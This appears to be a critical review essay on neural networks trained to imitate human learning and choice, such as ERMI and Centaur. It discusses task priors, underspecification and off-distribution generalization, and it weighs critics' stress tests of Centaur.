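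For function learning, Claude proposed pairs of quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, then wrote 20 pairs of numbers for each. The researchers fitted four kinds of curve to each of about 10,000 tasks and labelled the task with the kind that fit best. About 75 per cent were linear, 12 per cent exponential, 7 per cent quadratic and 6 per cent periodic, and the lines mostly had positive slopes and intercepts near zero. The labels are rough because the fitted quadratics had to turn at an input of zero and the fitted waves could not shift sideways, so some quadratic or periodic tasks may be mislabelled.

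The researchers then trained a small transformer on these tasks to predict each output from the pairs before it. The training included no human answers. They compared it with one other network of the same kind, trained on tasks from the prior of Lucas and colleagues.

The main test used drawings by 177 people, who had seen 24 scatter plots and drawn the function they thought lay behind each. On a scale from −1 to 1, ERMI's typical distance from the drawings was 0.13 where the points filled the plot and 0.15 where people had to extrapolate. The rival's distances were 0.16 and 0.21. ERMI was also closer than the rival to the answers of 14 people who had extrapolated a straight line, and its answers, like theirs, were too low.

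The rival model was weak. About 99 per cent of its training tasks were straight lines and none were exponential or periodic, while the scatter plots included quadratics and cubics. The researchers did not test EXAM, or the version of Lucas and colleagues' model that allows several relationships at once and had fitted the arch much better.

ERMI also made smaller errors on increasing lines than on decreasing ones, and larger errors on waves, as people do. This pattern follows almost directly from the mixture of tasks. But ERMI's error on waves, 1.55, is puzzling, because the outputs in this test lay between −1 and 1, so always answering 0 would give an average squared error of at most 1. If the two figures are on the same scale, the network did worse than it would have by ignoring the examples and answering 0, perhaps because its practice tasks stayed between −0.5 and 0.5.

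### Categories and decisions

For category learning, Claude wrote tasks such as deciding whether a food is healthy based on its sodium, fat and protein. The table shows average error rates on the six category types that Shepard and his co-workers studied.

| Learner | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| ERMI | 5.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
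| Network trained on categories with a straight boundary | 6.9% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 42.0% |
| Network trained on categories from random networks | 1.7% | 34.1% | 15.3% | 2.3% | 23.7% | 39.8% |
| Rational model of categorization | 13.3% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 17.2% | 21.3% | 33.6% |

ERMI is much closer to people than its rivals are. The researchers say that it finds the types difficult in the same order as people do, but their own averages contradict this. People find Type II clearly easier than Types III, IV and V, whereas ERMI does no better on it than on those three. ERMI's errors also vary much less between types than people's do, even though the researchers set how random its answers were to match the human data as closely as possible.

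They also estimated the share of people whose individual choices each model describes best. Among 96 adults who learned the first four types, the share was 43 per cent for ERMI and 41 per cent for the rational model, practically a tie. Among 60 people learning categories with six features, it was 32 per cent for ERMI, 24 per cent for a model that compares objects with remembered examples, and 20 per cent for a rule-based model.

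ERMI did best on decisions. In two experiments, people saw two aliens, each with two or four numerical attributes, and guessed which would win a contest. ERMI described 73 per cent of people better than any alternative model when there were two attributes, and 63 per cent when there were four. The alternatives were a rule that uses a single attribute, a rule that weights all attributes equally, an ordinary neural network and a network trained on hand-made tasks.

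The last of these competing models was trained on the same distribution of tasks that the experimenters used, in which a higher attribute value was as likely to hurt as to help, so no learner could do better in the experiment. People behaved more like ERMI, which suggests they brought in expectations from elsewhere. In Claude's tasks, 79 per cent of attributes were positively related to the outcome, so the relevant expectation may be that higher values are better.

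### Where the human prior comes from

ERMI's fits suggest that people learn functions roughly as if most relations were increasing lines. The researchers conclude that people have adapted to the world and that Claude's tasks reflect that world. But the preference for increasing lines could also come from the text Claude was trained on, or from the researchers' choices.

The researchers' evidence about the world comes from 60 real data sets, which they say contain a similar mixture of functions. Most had several inputs, and the researchers used a statistical test to keep only the one with the strongest straight-line relation to the output. This would make relationships in the world look straighter than they are. Training a network on the real data would have been a more direct test, but they did not do this.

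Claude's numbers are not measurements either. A model that writes 20 plausible values for calorie intake and weight may produce a neat increasing line because its own prior favours one, as GPT-3's did when it learned functions from a prompt. ERMI's prior would then come from a language model, and ultimately from human writing. But when Claude learned the six types of category from a prompt, their order of difficulty was not the same as for people, which complicates this explanation. If the human pattern is in the text, it shows more in the tasks Claude writes than in how Claude learns.

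Text can also reflect the world more accurately than people's beliefs do. GPT-4's answers about the reigns of pharaohs were more accurate than people's, so training a network on such tasks would probably make it less like people.

The researchers' choices influenced the tasks. Their prompts began, "I am a psychologist who wants to run a function learning experiment", and asked for outputs that were predictable from the inputs. Claude's training data probably included descriptions of such experiments, so it may have generated the kinds of functions that psychologists like to use. The researchers rejected GPT-4 because its category tasks had simple rules and resembled hand-made ones. Claude and GPT-4 generated different tasks even though both had learned from enormous amounts of human text.

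The researchers also rescaled each task to a common range. They appear to have rescaled both inputs and outputs, which turns every exact increasing line into y = x. A preference for lines through the origin would then come partly from the rescaling. The rival network's tasks were rescaled in the same way, so this does not explain why ERMI fitted people better.

Training a network on a hand-made mixture of lines, exponentials, quadratics and waves, in the same proportions as Claude's tasks, would show how much the language model contributes. If this network matched people as well as ERMI does, the language model would have contributed only those proportions and a preference for positive slopes. If it matched them less well, other details of Claude's tasks would matter too.

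Researchers who only want a network with a human prior can avoid the question by fitting the prior to people's answers. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a method that takes its hypotheses from language and learns the prior over them from human judgements, using a small network on top of a pretrained language model. The researchers regard language as a vast store of human concepts, but they found that a language model on its own was not effective at inductive reasoning. Other researchers fine-tune whole language models to imitate people's choices.

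## What imitation leaves undetermined outside its training data

Researchers usually judge an imitator by how well it predicts choices like those it trained on. That test says little about situations the training data don't cover. The argument that priors decide what happens there has three premises:

- Records of human behaviour constrain an imitator only on inputs like those in the records.
- Many functions fit the records equally well, and the imitator's own prior determines which of them it learns.
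- People also have to generalize when they meet something new, and their priors determine how they do it.

If all three are true, an imitator will reliably match people off-distribution only where its prior and theirs lead to the same answers. The two priors need not be identical, since different priors can agree about a particular input. Imitators may still succeed off-distribution, but their success depends on something the training data don't supply.

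The imitator's target is what people would do, which may differ from the correct answer. In DeLosh and colleagues' experiment, students who learned the arch answered about 81 on average at an amount of 99, where the true function is 10. Suppose an imitator trains on their answers for amounts between 30 and 70. If it works out the formula for the arch, it will answer 10 at 99 and imitate the students badly. If it instead continues in a straight line, it will answer about 80, close to their average.

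### Three imitators of y = x

Suppose people have learned the relation y = x, and an experimenter records their answers for inputs from 30 to 70. Three imitators train on these records and reproduce them perfectly. The experimenter then gives each imitator an input of 100.

| Imitator | Answer at 50 | Answer at 100 | Error at 100 if people answer 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the line | 50 | 100 | 0 |
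| Repeats the nearest example | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Returns to the average of the recorded answers | 50 | 50 | 50 |

ReLU networks tend to predict 100 and exemplar learners 70, while a Gaussian process with a short length scale would return to 50 if its prior mean were 50.

More records for inputs between 30 and 70 would not help the experimenter choose among the imitators, and neither would comparing them with new people's answers to the same inputs. A test that includes an input of 100 can also fail to reveal the problem if such inputs are rare. If 5 of 1,000 test inputs are 100 and the rest lie between 30 and 70, the third imitator is off by only 0.25 units on average, about a tenth of the students' error at the end of training in the bar-length experiment.

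If the experimenter added the answer at 100 to the training data, all three imitators would get it right, but at an input of 150 they would answer 150, 100 and about 51.

### Underspecification

Machine-learning researchers know this problem as underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define it in terms of a predictor's risk, which is its average error on the training distribution P:

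R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the predictor, X and Y are an input and its correct output drawn from P, and ℓ measures the error. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same low risk. This causes trouble when they have different inductive biases and so behave differently on other distributions. The three imitators all have zero risk on inputs between 30 and 70, so a pipeline that checks only the risk could return any of them.

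D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the predictor with the lowest risk has to rely on a misleading feature. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink predicts the diagnosis in the training data, so any network that scores as well as possible will use it. Identically trained networks should therefore all have this defect, whereas under underspecification they can differ.

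To look for such differences, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same networks with arbitrary changes, such as a different random seed, that did not affect ordinary test scores. They then ran stress tests, which check a network's behaviour on specially designed inputs. Results varied between the retrained networks in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records.

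Agreement between retrained copies shows that a pipeline has a consistent prior, but not that the prior is human. If a pipeline always produces the imitator that returns to 50, ten retrained copies will agree with one another, and all ten will differ from people. Some image networks, for example, consistently rely on texture where people rely on shape.

The training objective can also affect which rule a network learns when several fit the same data. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes networks that learned to turn statements into questions. "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The rules differ for "The dog that is barking can swim", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Earlier networks learned a rule based on word order, but when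 Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data with a more realistic objective, their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure, as people do.

### Four objections

One objection is that a language model is trained on far more text than any experiment records, so perhaps few inputs are unlike its training data. This objection has some force. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, describe models that saw one definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", and then interpreted new uses of it correctly. In their view, language models extrapolate from priors formed in training, and the prompt selects which priors apply.

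But no collection of text covers all combinations of circumstances. Forty yes-or-no features can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, so a collection of ten trillion words would average about nine words per combination. A model must therefore treat most new situations like old ones that are similar in some respects, and ignore the differences. Its prior determines which respects matter, so the same issue arises again, though it is harder to see.

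Bonial and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which models did consistently worse on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. This is weak evidence about current models, which are much better at arithmetic, and weak evidence that models differ from people, who would also find base 9 harder.

Text contains both the evidence people had and the conclusions they drew beyond it, as in forecasts, diagnoses and guesses in stories. A model that learns to predict these conclusions should come to extrapolate somewhat like the people who wrote them, for the same reason that a network trained on many small tasks learns the prior those tasks were drawn from. ERMI, which was trained on tasks generated by a language model, gives this idea some support.

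This objection weakens the argument most, because an imitator's in-context prior could be nearly human even if its in-weights prior is not. However, the model must still generalize from the conclusions it has read to kinds of conclusion it has not, and its in-weights prior affects how. Text is also an uneven record of how people think. People write down conclusions they consider worth sharing, usually after some reflection, and leave much of what they do unrecorded.

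Even when people disagree about how to extrapolate, with some continuing the function and others staying near the examples, an imitator can try to match the proportions of their answers. If 80 per cent of people answer 100 in the y = x example and 20 per cent answer 70, a good imitator would answer 100 with probability 0.8 and 70 with probability 0.2.

Disagreement between the groups makes the problem harder. Both groups give the same answers between 30 and 70, so an imitator can't learn from these how many people belong to each group. It could learn the proportions only from other behaviour that correlates with group membership.

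Bars and coins are unlike values and plans, which limits what the experiments can show. People's expectations differ even between words and coins, and GPT-4 resembled people on lifespans but not on coins.

The argument assumes only that people have some prior about values too, and does not require the results about bars to carry over to values. Suppose the records contain thousands of cases in which someone helped a person by keeping a promise to them. An imitator could learn to keep promises or to help people, and the two rules differ only when keeping a promise would do harm. A researcher would have to test both people and the imitator on such cases to find out which rule each favours.

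### Centaur

Centaur is the largest test so far of a model that imitates human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. Their training data, Psych-101, consists of 160 psychological experiments written out as text, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They left Llama's weights unchanged, added 0.15 per cent as many new ones, and trained the new weights to predict only the words that stood for people's choices.

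Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They measured the average negative log probability that Centaur gave to each person's actual choice. The table converts these averages into typical probabilities, so higher is better. Psychologists designed the cognitive models for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
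|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice between three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from a law school admission test | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur predicted new people's behavior better than Llama in every experiment, and better than the cognitive models in all but one. But testing on new people in familiar experiments stays within the training distribution, so the three imitators of y = x would all pass.

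The other rows are more relevant because their experiments were not in the training data, Psych-101. The second experiment has the same structure as one in Psych-101, but with magic carpets instead of spaceships. The third experiment adds another option to a familiar task with two slot machines, and Psych-101 also contained tasks with more than three options. Only the logic questions come from a new domain, and Binz and colleagues deliberately excluded studies of logical reasoning from the training data.

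Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did well less consistently. Something Centaur learned from the recorded experiments therefore carried over to others, but the results don't show what.

Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur's simulated participants differ from one another in the way people do. In one task, some people rely on a model of how their actions lead to rewards, others repeat actions that were rewarded, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same range. Reproducing this range is easier than the case of the 80 and 20 per cent, because the two kinds of learner make different choices in the recorded trials, so the training data reflect their proportions.

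### What Centaur's critics found

Several groups have since run stress tests, in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, on Centaur. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, reports that much of Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur outperformed those models even when the prompt contained no psychological task, and did worse than them on other tasks when the researchers removed the choice history.

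Such patterns alone can make a model predict better than chance. If a person choosing between two slot machines repeats their last choice 90 per cent of the time, a model that always gives a repeat a probability of 0.9 will assign the person's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 72 per cent, without using the rewards. Chance would be 50 per cent. Because people tend to repeat their choices in many tasks, a model that learned this tendency would also predict better in experiments outside its training data.

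Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, kept only the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

| What the prompt contained | Centaur compared with the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| Record of the trials, no instructions | Better on all four tasks |
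| Record of the trials, with the order to answer J | Better on all four tasks |
| Choices only | Better on two of the four |

Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts than in any of these conditions, so it does use the task information. Liu and Ding conclude that the model does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They add that this doesn't invalidate the general approach.

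The test that instructed Centaur to answer J is less decisive than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do next, and the prompt still contained the participant's earlier choices, which did not follow the instruction. A person predicting that participant would also stop expecting J after a few trials. Removing the earlier choices as well, or looking only at the first trial, would be a cleaner test.

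Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, separated two abilities that imitation requires. In prediction, the model sees a person's real choices up to each trial and predicts the next one, so its own predictions never enter the prompt. In generation, the model makes all the choices itself and each one becomes part of the next prompt, so its own choices can take it off-distribution. If a model has a 1 in 50 chance on each trial of making a choice that no person would make, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will make at least one such choice in 50 trials.

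They ran three tasks:

- In a reversal task, one slot machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did. When it generated its own, it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some of the 32 runs it never changed machines. Llama's generated behaviour was closer to the expected pattern.
- In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six free choices ahead of them than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialized model, but its own choices did not show this effect.
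- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on it. The specialized model did better at both prediction and generation, and Centaur made many more errors than people.

The reversal result is less direct evidence about people, because a simple learning model, not human participants, made the choices to be predicted. The horizon result seems to conflict with the original paper, in which Centaur also generated its own choices on that task. There, Binz and colleagues found that it earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Both findings could be true because they concern different statistics, and two players can earn the same total while changing their choices in different ways as the game goes on. This is a reason to compare an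 imitator with people on several measures.

Namazova and colleagues point out that researchers usually fit cognitive models to each person and test them on that person's remaining trials. Predicting entirely new people puts these models at a disadvantage, so Centaur's lead over them is partly due to the choice of test.

*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story on the site Kritik Bakış, describes failures of Centaur found by Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues. It reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that it would respond in 1 millisecond when Bowers's team prompted it to. Centaur had trained on people's memory for lists of digits, because Psych-101 includes a digit-span task. Its recall of a much longer list fits the argument that a human limit that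 shapes every recorded answer need not become a limit in the imitator, which has the whole list in its prompt.

Bowers and his colleagues argue more broadly in their preprint, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, that nobody has subjected Centaur to severe tests and that successful prediction is not explanation, though they praise the data set. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, one that could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference from matching behaviour to matching mechanisms. An imitator can be useful without explaining anything, but if its mechanism differs from the human one, a good fit on familiar inputs is a weaker reason to expect a good fit elsewhere.

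Centaur's developers anticipated part of this criticism by testing the model on non-human behaviour. In a game where players predict the responses of either people or an artificial agent, Centaur correctly predicted 64 per cent of people's responses and 35 per cent of the agent's. Human players showed a similar gap. This suggests that the finished model is specialized for predicting people, but it doesn't refute the claim that the same training method could fit other data just as well.

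Centaur's developers have said little in reply to the later tests. They did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study before the article came out. However, Namazova and colleagues thank Marcel Binz, who led the Centaur project, for feedback on how to use and evaluate the model.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate 25 participants for each of fifty experiments, then tested the theories that AI agents built from this work on ten human experiments as well. According to its title, such theories can generalize to humans. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that Centaur's data are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but that researchers must keep checking any such simulator against human data it has not seen. Researchers can do this for experiments that people can take part in, but not for situations that nobody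 has yet faced, which is where an imitator's prior matters most.

### Whether language models have human-like priors

Researchers draw opposite conclusions about language models' priors from two kinds of evidence. Griffiths and colleagues discuss both in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

The evidence against human-like priors is that the models need far more data than people do. They train on trillions of words, while estimates for a human learner are between 10 and 100 million, so a model that reads one trillion words gets 10,000 to 100,000 times as many as a person. Models trained on a human-sized amount are much less capable. A good prior lets a learner manage with little evidence, so this suggests that the models start with the wrong one.

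The comparison is not quite fair, because children also learn from what they see, touch and do, and babies seem to be born with a tendency to track objects and look for causes. Needing more data also doesn't show which hypotheses a model favours. A learner with only weak preferences would need many examples too, and might still end up with the same beliefs as a person. The difference in data is a reason to expect trouble mainly where text is scarce, because the likelihood is less able to outweigh the prior there.

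The evidence on the other side comes from trained language models, which learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, solve analogies and combine familiar ideas in new ways. Researchers once thought these abilities required built-in symbolic rules. The models also share some human weaknesses, such as judging the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

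The two bodies of evidence are compatible because they concern different priors. The need for data applies to in-weights learning from scratch, while the human-like behaviour appears in in-context learning after training. Both priors matter for an imitator like Centaur, which starts from a pretrained model that may already generalize in a fairly human way and then updates its weights on a comparatively small set of human choices.

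Some failures of finished models are still hard to reconcile with a human prior. Griffiths and colleagues note that misspellings, changes in capitalization or a different tone can lead language models to respond unsafely to dangerous requests, though most people would see the request as the same. Futrell and Mahowald defend studying language models for insight into human language, but they accept that the models' internal representations don't always generalize as people seem to.

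### What a measured match predicts

If people and a model see the same ambiguous examples and their answers have the same distribution, it is reasonable to expect them to agree on new examples of the same kind, in a similar format, when the model again learns from its prompt.

The match between the model's answers and people's is not good evidence about what would happen if the researcher fine-tuned the model on those examples, since Chan and colleagues found that transformers can generalize differently from information stored in their weights than from information in a prompt. It also doesn't show that the model's answers will be correct, because people's answers may be wrong.

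Even on one task, two learners can agree on every answer and still have different priors. Suppose people consider a straight line 8 times as probable as a curve that levels off, while a model considers it only twice as probable. If both choose the more probable one, both will continue in a straight line, and the researcher will record a perfect match. If both then see noisy examples that are 4 times as probable under the curve, people will still favour the line by 2 to 1, but the model will favour the curve by 2 to 1, so their answers will differ.

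If both learners had answered by sampling, their first answers would have shown the difference between their priors. If they always give their best guess, the researcher has to vary the strength of the evidence and find the point at which each learner changes its answer.
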